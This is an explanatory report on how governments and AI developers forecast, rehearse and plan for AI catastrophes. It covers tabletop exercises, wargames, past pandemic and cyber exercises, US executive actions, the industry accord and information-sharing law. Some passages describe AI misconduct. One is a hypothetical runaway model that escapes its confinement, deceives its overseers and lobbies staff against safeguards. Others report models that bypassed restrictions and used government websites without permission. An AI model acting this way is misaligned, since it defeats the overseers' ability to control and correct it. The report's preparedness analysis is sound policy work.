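# How governments and AI companies forecast, rehearse and plan for AI catastrophes

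## What governments and AI companies plan for together, and why

AI emergency preparedness means getting ready for a disaster that an AI system causes or helps someone cause. Its methods come from civil defence, public health and the armed forces. Planners estimate which disasters are likely, rehearse them with the people who would have to respond, and write down who will do what. A government can do most of this by itself for a flood or an earthquake, but not for AI, because much of what officials would need to know in an emergency is known only to staff at the few private companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These companies are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

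A frontier developer tests a model before release and watches for misuse afterwards, so its staff may be the first to learn that a model can write working attack software, or that a customer keeps asking it about dangerous viruses. They usually cannot tell whether that customer is a curious student or works for a hostile state. They can close the account, but they cannot arrest anyone or order a power company to disconnect its control systems. Governments have intelligence services, legal powers and emergency services, but they may not know that anything has happened.

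*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this gap with a hypothetical emergency in which a company's new model speeds up the company's own AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that the model can find flaws in the software that confines it and is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it. A few employees are worried, but they don't know whom in government to call or whether anyone would take them seriously. Officials have heard that AI research might accelerate out of control, but they rank this risk below misuse and competition with China. Wasil and colleagues want regular government interviews with developers' staff, a hotline whose operators can recognise an AI emergency, and auditors who work inside the companies as resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. They claim only that the scenario is plausible, so it shows where information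 would get stuck but not how often this would happen.

### From forecast to plan

To see how the parts of this work fit together, suppose an AI developer and its government's cyber agency are worried about the electricity grid.

The planners begin with a *forecast*, an estimate of how likely something is by a given date. A panel sees a 20 percent chance that, within a year, a publicly available model will let people with little training break into a regional power grid's control systems. A probability doesn't give the planners events to rehearse, so they turn it into a *scenario*, an invented course of events on which they base an exercise or plan. In this scenario, a criminal group uses an account with the model's developer to shut down substations in January, two days after the developer's monitoring staff notice odd requests.

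Twenty people from the company, the agency and the grid operator then hold a *tabletop exercise*, a guided discussion in which participants say what they would do as a scripted crisis unfolds. Two hours in, the facilitator announces that the criminals have opened another account, this time with a rival developer. This is an *inject*, new information that forces a decision. Somebody ought to warn the rival, but nobody in the room knows whether the company may lawfully share a customer's details, or whom to call at midnight.

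The organisers put both failures into an *after-action report*, a written account of what an exercise or a real response showed and what should change. In American practice, according to the trade publication HSToday, the report comes with an improvement plan that lists corrective actions. In this example, the planners settle the legal question and write a *contingency plan*, which sets out in advance who does what if a named kind of crisis occurs. Once the monitoring staff confirm an attack on grid controls, the duty manager must call the agency within an hour, and the agency must warn the other developers. The confirmation is the plan's *trigger*, an event agreed in advance that sets off a step.

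A plan that reads well may still fail against somebody who is trying to defeat it, so the planners test theirs in a *wargame*. The players usually face an opposing side, and their decisions change what happens next. In this game, one team plays the criminals. When the company closes their account, they switch to a model run on their own computers, and the hour's delay leads to the loss of two more substations. Umpires decide what follows from the players' moves, including how many substations are lost, by using rules, dice, expert opinion or a computer model. This is called *adjudication*. Afterwards the planners shorten the delay, and the forecasters get a new question about how soon a freely downloadable model will be good enough for the same attack.

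Real projects seldom follow such a neat order, and tabletops and wargames overlap. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US disaster agency FEMA, covers a basic tabletop, in which the situation never changes, and an advanced one, in which scripted messages change it and players' decisions affect what follows. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) distinguishes wargames by the way decisions and events drive each other. The ministry did not adopt NATO's definition at the time because it left out players' decisions. NATO's own wargaming handbook now gives priority to those decisions, the friction introduced by the game's mechanics, and the feedback players get.

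FEMA also has a category for exercises in which people act rather than just talk. In a functional exercise, staff work through the crisis in real time, but they usually only simulate moving people and equipment. A full-scale exercise may send real crews to a real site.

A wargame can show that a plan fails, and sometimes where, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. If the criminals win four games out of five, that doesn't mean a real attack has an 80 percent chance of success, because the result depends on who played and on what the umpires believed about grids. CICDE's *Wargaming Handbook* (2024), from the French armed forces' doctrine centre, states that wargaming is not a tool for prediction.

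### Four kinds of catastrophe

Most AI exercises and plans concern one of four disasters. The first is an AI-enabled cyberattack on infrastructure, in which attackers use a model to find and exploit flaws in the systems that run power, water, hospitals or food supply. The second is an AI-aided biological threat, in which a model helps someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen. Both start with a person who intends harm, and the AI company may be able to detect that person, but only if they use the company's own service.

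That condition matters a good deal. In Wasil and colleagues' cyber scenario, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The thief can then run the model where the developer can't monitor its use or cut off access by closing an account. In their biological scenario, users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Wasil and colleagues' scenario of a runaway research model is an example, and each step in it looks reasonable from inside the company. The company fears a less careful competitor, so it hands much of its research to the model. The model's abilities then grow faster than anyone's understanding of its goals. It wins the staff's trust with useful scientific ideas and helps its allies in the company argue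 against colleagues who want stronger safeguards. Researchers disagree about the scenario's assumptions, such as the claim that developers may be unable to control what goals an AI agent acquires. The scenario is awkward for planners because the emergency happens inside the company that is also the main source of information about it, and some of the company's staff may be defending the system that others want to shut down.

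The last kind is an international crisis over an AI race, in which rival states misread each other's systems or intentions and a confrontation grows. OpenAI's geopolitics team and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on such dangers with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The proceedings, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues' *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describe several ways a crisis could start or worsen. An AI system may malfunction, leaders or operators may use one badly and inflame a tense situation, or uncertainty about how an algorithm will behave may keep a state from signalling its intentions clearly to its adversary. These dangers involve misperception more than racing. Racing contributes because, as Shoker and colleagues observe, states hardly ever limit their own capabilities without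 a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. The remedies they list include crisis hotlines, incident sharing and tabletop exercises.

The four scenarios overlap. Competition drives the loss-of-control scenario, and a cyberattack that looks like the work of a foreign government could start the international crisis. They still need separate plans because different parts of a government are responsible for them. A health department knows how to respond to a pathogen, but it is much less clear who should handle a model that its makers cannot stop. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called for a clearer division of these duties and pointed out that the US National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risk.

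### The main bodies

In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) deals with cyberattacks on infrastructure. It works with companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which has held two tabletop exercises on AI incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* covers these exercises.

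A centre in the Commerce Department, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, is responsible for testing advanced models. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which Carvao (2025) read as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. Its current name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), uses the terminology of the September 2026 order that Leong (2026) covers in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. The centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as the industry's main government contact for testing. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and the evaluations it leads are unclassified. It is meant to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity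 and chemical weapons given as examples. Loss of control is not listed, though the wording does not rule it out.

The UK AI Security Institute is the nearest British counterpart. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and its staff test advanced models and study safeguards. RAND is an American non-profit research organisation that has designed wargames since the early Cold War and now runs AI crisis exercises for senior officials. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, ranks above the American agencies. CBS News reported its creation in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

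### What older exercises achieved

These bodies all use an existing method, the wargame. Two Prussian officers, a father and son named von Reiswitz, devised its modern form in the 1820s, and it has long been used outside the army. General Carsten Breuer, who led the German government's crisis team during the coronavirus pandemic, recalls in the Bundeswehr's wargaming handbook that he and his staff used the Prussian method to think through the next wave of infections.

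A good exercise can reveal an error that nobody had noticed in the written plan. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month British wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected 42 ships to carry the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days, by which time France had lost. Britain reworked its mobilisation plans. The Ministry of Defence gives much of the credit for this change to one of the game's designers, who made sure that its results came up in Parliament.

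The closest model for AI exercises with companies is Cyber Storm, a series that began in 2006 and that CISA sponsors every two years. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), the after-action report on the ninth exercise, covers three days in April 2024 with more than 2,200 participants from 35 federal departments and agencies, more than 100 companies, 13 states and 11 partner countries. Most participants played from their usual desks while controllers ran the exercise from CISA's headquarters in Virginia. In the scenario, a fictional group of hackers called the NS9 Snakes broke into badly configured cloud services, and food and agriculture were hit hardest.

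Many customers learned during the game that their cloud provider could see very little of what was happening inside their systems. Each side had assumed the other was watching. An AI developer and a power company that uses its model could easily make the same mistake. Eighteen years into the series, participants also had a poor grasp of how federal agencies coordinate in a major cyber incident. CISA concluded that companies might report attacks sooner if the government passed information back to them faster and more widely. AI has since entered the series. HSToday's *CISA's Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises* lists AI risks among the threats facing the tenth edition.

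Pandemic exercises have a more troubling record. In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rehearsed an outbreak of a new influenza with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (HHS, 2020) found that HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It also found that HHS would need more than $10 billion in new funding immediately, and that the country could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines. The report is dated January 2020, when the coronavirus was already spreading in China, so HHS had no time to act on the findings.

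In October 2016, more than three years before the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a severe influenza pandemic. The final report found the country's preparedness "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), 14 of the exercise's 22 lessons were still incomplete in June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic. Social care, a problem identified repeatedly in exercises, was one of the gaps.

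So little happened partly because planning for a British exit from the European Union without a deal drew staff away. The National Audit Office's *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) found that 56 of the 94 full-time posts in the government's emergency planning secretariat were moved to that work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry did not accept this as the whole explanation, since the work on Cygnus was going to miss its 2018 deadline anyway. It also blamed officials for producing plans and guidance instead of building capacity, and staff turnover so quick that departments lost what they had learned. The Inquiry heard that central government had kept the lessons from local government, as Peters reported in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*. Councils arrange much of England's social care, where the exercise had found one of the largest gaps, so the people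 who could have closed that gap did not know about the finding.

Cygnus had some value. A draft bill that followed it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, as the National Audit Office acknowledges. But following all its lessons would not have made Britain ready for Covid-19, because an exercise only tests plans for the disaster its designers choose. The planners had prepared for influenza and for rare, very deadly infections such as Ebola, and had no specific plan for a disease that spreads widely through people without symptoms.

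The Inquiry recommends that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, and an action plan setting out who will do what within six months. The only exception is for national security. Exercises on AI catastrophes will often qualify for it, so the people who run them will need another way to make sure someone acts on the results.

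## Agreeing the terms between government and companies

An AI exercise or response plan needs the developers' staff. A government can invite the companies to take part, sign an agreement with them, or pass a law that requires them to.

Inviting a company to take part is the fastest option, since an agency can call and hold a tabletop exercise the next month. The company's engineers may also talk more freely about a weakness if nothing they say can lead to a fine. But the company can refuse, send public-affairs staff instead of engineers, or stop coming once the findings become embarrassing.

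A signed agreement takes longer to negotiate, but it records which models the government will see, when, and who may read the results. In 2024 the US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover the other frontier developers.

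A legal duty, backed by penalties, covers companies that would rather not take part. The European Union has imposed one through its AI Act, which requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission can fine companies that don't comply. Laws take years to pass, though, and a company facing a fine may let its lawyers decide what its engineers can tell officials.

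It is hard to tell how candid companies are under voluntary arrangements, because the evidence is thin and mixed. In October 2026 Anthropic reported to the State Department, on its own initiative, that a model under test had sent visa applications to the department's live website. A month earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups had said in a letter to Senate leaders that AI companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Neither case is strong evidence, because ARI campaigns for regulation and Anthropic had good reasons to report the incident before someone else did.

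A legal duty would also leave the government knowing less than the companies, which is its main weakness. Even an inspector with full legal powers has to know which records to ask for. The think tank CNAS (2025) found that expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of firms while officials tried to catch up.

The terms can differ by task. An exercise can go ahead without one of the developers, though it will be less realistic. A company's absence matters more for a warning system, because the emergency may start at the company that declined to join.

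### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government has relied on invitations and agreements. President Trump began his second term by telling officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) attributes the later change in policy partly to evidence that models were bypassing their developers' restrictions, and partly to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That model was so good at finding flaws in existing software that it could have helped attackers break into sensitive systems.

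Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides after consulting other officials, with the help of a classified benchmarking process that measures models' skill at cyber operations. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

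Thirty days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. The period also ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days and that Trump put off signing it after the industry objected. According to an editor's note in Pompilio (2026), *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, the signed text is nearly identical to the draft Politico leaked in May. If both are right, the length of the review was one of the few things the companies wanted changed, and it was shortened.

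Only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it is covered, which is a bigger limit for disaster planning. A model that could help someone make a pathogen, or that its developer struggled to control, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Under the order, this part also cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing or approval before release.

The Congressional Research Service says such a scheme could miss dangers if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that the government's own systems would become a target because they would hold sensitive details about models and cyber threats. A company that takes part may face probing questions about how it built and trained its model, and in exchange may get closer security help from the agencies.

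The order's other main creation is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, through which the government, AI developers and infrastructure operators find software flaws, check that they are real, and decide which to fix first. The Treasury leads it, with the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Cyber Director. Agencies were supposed to form it by 2 July, and the White House announced it in the middle of that month, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget.

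The clearinghouse is the part of the order closest to a standing emergency body, because its members have a reason to talk every week. But it deals with software flaws, so a developer that couldn't stop one of its models would have to seek help elsewhere.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Newsday. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should come from democratic institutions, with input from experts and the public. However, the administration finalised the voluntary testing framework in August and had still not published it when CBS News reported on it on 10 September. Outsiders therefore could not check what the developers had agreed to, and planners in state governments or hospital systems could not know which models federal officials would see in advance.

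### The Accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The list does not include Microsoft or Amazon, which also develop large models, or any foreign developer.

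The Accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and it should make sure that models do not break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
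3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies have similar layers of internal control and audit. The scheme's chain of responsibility is clear but ends at the company's own board. In Mascellino's account of the terms, nobody has to report an auditor's findings to the government. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice.

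The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but it leaves open making its measures law later. Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", but Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that by early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises.

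The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced a few days after the signing, is the closest thing to a body that might do so. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a "short 120-day window" to work out how the government should handle the technology (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The window closes on 12 February 2027.

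At the same meeting the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third subject matters because the examples of risks CAISSI is meant to focus on do not include loss of control. The report's subjects do not include a crisis between rival states.

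*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord, and that Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. If it works, the system would address the complaint by Wasil and colleagues that worried employees don't know whom in government to call.

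### Is the October demand binding?

The task force told AI companies to report incidents before it had held that first meeting. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had used government websites and other systems without permission. In its statement of 9 October, the task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process "is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

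Some reports described this as a new legal requirement. Curi and colleagues wrote that officials were now "mandating" reports from all AI companies, and Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, also called the process mandatory. But Aydogan's article summarizes theirs, so it isn't an independent source. Both articles also say that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, more carefully described it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

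As published, the demand does not create a legal duty. The statement cites no statute, regulation or executive order. It refers to "a memorandum of understanding" with the developers, presumably the Accord, which creates no regulatory requirements. A White House task force cannot make binding rules for private companies unless a law gives it that power. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules when it met six days later, according to a White House account that Stan cites. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices for handling incidents during AI training. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes these practices as voluntary.

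The demand also doesn't define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or name an office to contact, all of which a company's duty officer would need to know. "Immediately" could mean as soon as monitoring staff see something odd, or once an investigation has confirmed it, which may be weeks later. Michael's reporting system may settle these points.

A company would still be unwise to ignore the demand. Some state laws do require large developers to submit reports, regardless of what the White House wants. Executive Order 14409 tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, though this leaves open who pays when a model does damage by itself. The government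 is also a large customer. After Anthropic tried to limit the Pentagon's use of its model Claude, the Defense Secretary declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Klare describes as essentially barring it from federal contracts.

This sort of pressure works best on companies that want federal business or fear a public quarrel with the president. It has much less effect on small developers that have neither concern, and on foreign developers.

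Even if every company complied, the government would get reports only of what the companies noticed. Liability could also discourage reporting, because a company's lawyers may see an early report as evidence for a future lawsuit. According to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), the task force recommended in November some regulatory relief for companies that voluntarily report cyber incidents.

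### Getting rivals into one room

An exercise on a cyberattack like the one in the earlier grid example needs at least two competing developers, because attackers may switch from one company's model to another's. American law makes such joint exercises harder in two ways.

The first is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which Congress passed to stop private interests from advising the government in secret. If an agency sets up or uses a group that includes outsiders to get its collective advice, the group generally needs a charter, balanced membership, public notice of its meetings and records that the public can see. Officials can close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, but they have to justify it. They could probably close a session on how a model might shut down a power grid, but the paperwork would take too long in an emergency.

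The rules exempt groups made up entirely of federal officials, as well as meetings where officials only exchange facts with companies or ask each person for an individual opinion. So a tabletop exercise can usually avoid the law if its organisers don't ask the companies for a joint recommendation. The after-action report is riskier, but organisers can deal with this by having the agency write the findings itself after asking each company separately for comments.

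American officials had an easier solution from 2006, when the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, using a power to exempt its committees from the 1972 act. Banks, power companies, hospitals and others could meet officials there in private and plan together. The department abolished the council in March 2025. Companies lost legal cover they had valued, and each meeting then needed its own legal justification. Officials later began work on a replacement.

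In April 2024 the same department had also set up a body specifically for AI, the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Its more than 20 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with infrastructure executives, academics and civil-rights leaders. That November the board issued a framework dividing responsibility for safe AI in critical infrastructure among developers, cloud companies, operators and governments. The board existed at the minister's invitation, and its work ended in January 2025, when the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. Amodei, Pichai and Huang, who had sat on the board, had to start again with the Accord, which they signed 20 months later.

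The other obstacle is competition law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals can usually discuss a shared security threat without much legal risk, and the Justice Department and the FTC said in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to break the law. The risk grows when rivals discuss prices, customers or launch dates. If three developers agreed during a crisis to hold back their next models for a month, that might be the safest thing they could do, but a court could see it as competitors agreeing to restrict supply.

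Government encouragement would not necessarily protect AI companies from antitrust suits. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. Ferguson, one of the two federal competition enforcers, sits on the task force, which should reassure the AI companies somewhat, but he can't stop state attorneys general or private companies from suing.

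This matters for the Accord because the signatories promised to meet regularly. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. It could give rivals a permanent place to plan and rehearse together, but it could also set standards that suit its largest members and are hard for newcomers to meet. Competition authorities watch industry standards closely partly for this reason.

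Section 708 of the Defense Production Act could deal with both problems. It allows the government to approve voluntary agreements between competitors when national defence or preparedness requires them. Companies that follow an approved agreement get a defence against competition claims, and their meetings under it are exempt from the advisory-committee rules. The disaster agency FEMA used this power in 2020 so that rival makers and distributors of medical supplies could coordinate during the Covid-19 pandemic. Approval takes time, so planners would need to get an agreement approved before an emergency. Executive Order 14409 does not invoke this power.

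### Secrecy, ad hoc dealing and CAISSI

Critics of the American arrangements object first to their secrecy. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was working on secret safety measures with the companies, and that lawmakers were attacking its "ad-hoc" AI strategy. The two complaints are connected, because when the terms are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats all the companies alike or whether one has won easier terms in exchange for something else.

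The Congressional Research Service cites an example of such case-by-case power. Although its general policy was voluntary, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the June order *AI Governance by Phone Call*. A phone call is quick, which helps in an emergency, but a plan has to work even when the people who normally make the calls are unavailable. Companies also can't rehearse a rule that officials haven't shared with them.

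The administration replies that cooperation works better than regulation, a preference the vice president defended on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). There is also a good case for classifying the test questions, because a published benchmark for offensive hacking could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. It's harder to see how this justifies withholding the whole framework, including who takes part and what happens if a model does badly.

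A different worry about CAISSI is that politics may influence the government's own tests. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. In November, the Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried, cited two unnamed former government officials who said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked.

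A White House official explained the move to The Information by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly, so the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions. The Associated Press reports that others argue being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre now gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since.

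No one has shown that the White House changed a test result. But the centre had stopped publishing its reports by August, when members of Congress began asking why, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Without published results, outsiders would have trouble detecting interference. That would matter in an emergency, when a governor or a foreign government would have to decide whether to believe an American statement that a model was safe.

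### The British agreements

The UK AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model either. It tests models under voluntary agreements that developers can leave. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Neither is legally binding. Both cover work with the institute on AI capabilities and security risks, but also the use of the companies' products in public services. The OpenAI memorandum also covers possible investment in British data centres.

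Discussing safety alongside business may help to keep a company cooperating, but it also gives ministers a reason not to upset a company whose investment they want. The institute is part of a government department, so a British minister could control its work without much legal difficulty.

The institute's advantages over CAISSI are mostly money and continuity. It has about eight times the budget, and it has kept publishing test results, so outsiders can judge some of its work. The British experience suggests that a testing body can get quite extensive access through voluntary agreements when it has enough skilled staff to be useful to developers. It doesn't show what would happen if a developer refused, say because a test threatened to delay an important launch. Since the leading developers are mostly American, British law might not apply to their unreleased models, and agreements may be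 the best that a middle-sized country can get.

### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace some of these voluntary terms with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer, compares three proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws, and none had passed by 4 December.

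Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three in that it sets no binding federal safety standards. It would therefore fall short of the mandatory government-set standards and compulsory independent audits that ARI and its allies asked the Senate for in September. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Executive Order 14409 states that it does not authorise this kind of requirement.

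Requiring approval before release gives officials a set time to see a model and the power to block its release. It's less useful against dangers that arise earlier. Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario takes place inside the company before any release, so a regulator who waited for a release application might learn of it too late.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much like the resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues proposed. The evaluators could learn who does what and notice when staff became worried, and they would already know whom to call in government. They might also come to see things as the company does, as inspectors in other industries sometimes have. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require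 limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The government would need to fill these posts with people who understand frontier models, and the AI companies are competing for them. Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, government evaluators would probably not arrive until the middle of 2028.

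## Sharing sensitive information

Once a company and a government have agreed to work together, their staff have to decide what to tell each other. A developer's description of a weakness in its model may be useful to a competitor, a court or an attacker. An official who explains why the government is worried about a particular power company may reveal the source of the warning.

### What each side holds

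| Holder | Information | Who disclosure could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Results of tests for dangerous abilities | The public, if the results show attackers which model or method to try |
| Company | Security flaws that nobody has fixed yet | Customers, and people who depend on the customers' systems |
| Company | User data, such as account details and conversations | Users, including innocent ones whose questions looked suspicious |
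| Company | Trade secrets, such as training methods and launch dates | The company and its investors, and the public if a hostile state benefits |
| Government | Classified intelligence about hackers and hostile states | Informants, allies who supplied the intelligence, and operations in progress |
| Government | Its own weaknesses, such as outdated systems or low medical stocks | People who rely on those services |

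Both sides also fear embarrassment, which they can easily pass off as one of these dangers. A company can call a failed safety test a trade secret, and an official can classify a shortage. Asking who would be hurt if the information got out, and for how long, helps tell the difference. An informant's name may be dangerous to reveal for decades, while a software flaw may be dangerous to reveal for only a few weeks, until customers install the fix, so exercise organisers can often wait and use it then.

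The players in the earlier grid example were stopped by the question of whether a company may legally share a customer's details. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids communications providers to hand over the contents of customers' messages, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, or to protect the provider's own service. It lets providers give account records, such as names and payment details, to other companies but not freely to the government. It is uncertain how far these rules apply to chatbot conversations. If they do apply, the developer could probably tell its rival whose account it had closed, but it would usually need an emergency or a court order before showing the police what the customer had typed.

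### Labels and legal protections

The simplest protection is the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that tell recipients how far they may pass information on. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it, and the current version dates from 2022.

- **Red** information is only for the individuals who receive it, such as the people in a meeting.
- **Amber** information may go to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know. A stricter version, amber+strict, leaves out the clients.
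- **Green** information may circulate in a wider community, such as all power companies, but not in public.
- **Clear** information may go to anyone.

The sender chooses the label, and recipients follow it because they want to keep receiving information. The label has no legal force, so it cannot block a subpoena or a request under freedom-of-information law. A cautious sender can also keep a warning from the people who need it. If a company marks a report red, the official who reads it can't pass it to the power company engineers who would have to fix the problem.

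*Protected critical infrastructure information* is a legal status that Congress created in 2002 and CISA administers. A company voluntarily submits information and asks for the status. If CISA accepts the submission, agencies may not release it to the public or use it for regulation, and nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. An official who leaks it can face criminal charges. But the information has to concern the security of critical infrastructure, and the status doesn't cover facts that the government obtains independently. A report that a model can break into substation controls would probably qualify, but a report that an unreleased model had deceived its testers might not, since it's hard to argue that a model in a laboratory is critical infrastructure.

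The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but it exempts classified material, trade secrets, confidential commercial information, and anything that another statute keeps secret. The Supreme Court made the commercial exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A company no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm, only that it normally keeps the information private, at least if the government has promised to keep it private too. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has similar exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information given in confidence. These exemptions apply only to requests from the public, so they don't protect a company against leaks, court orders or a congressional committee.

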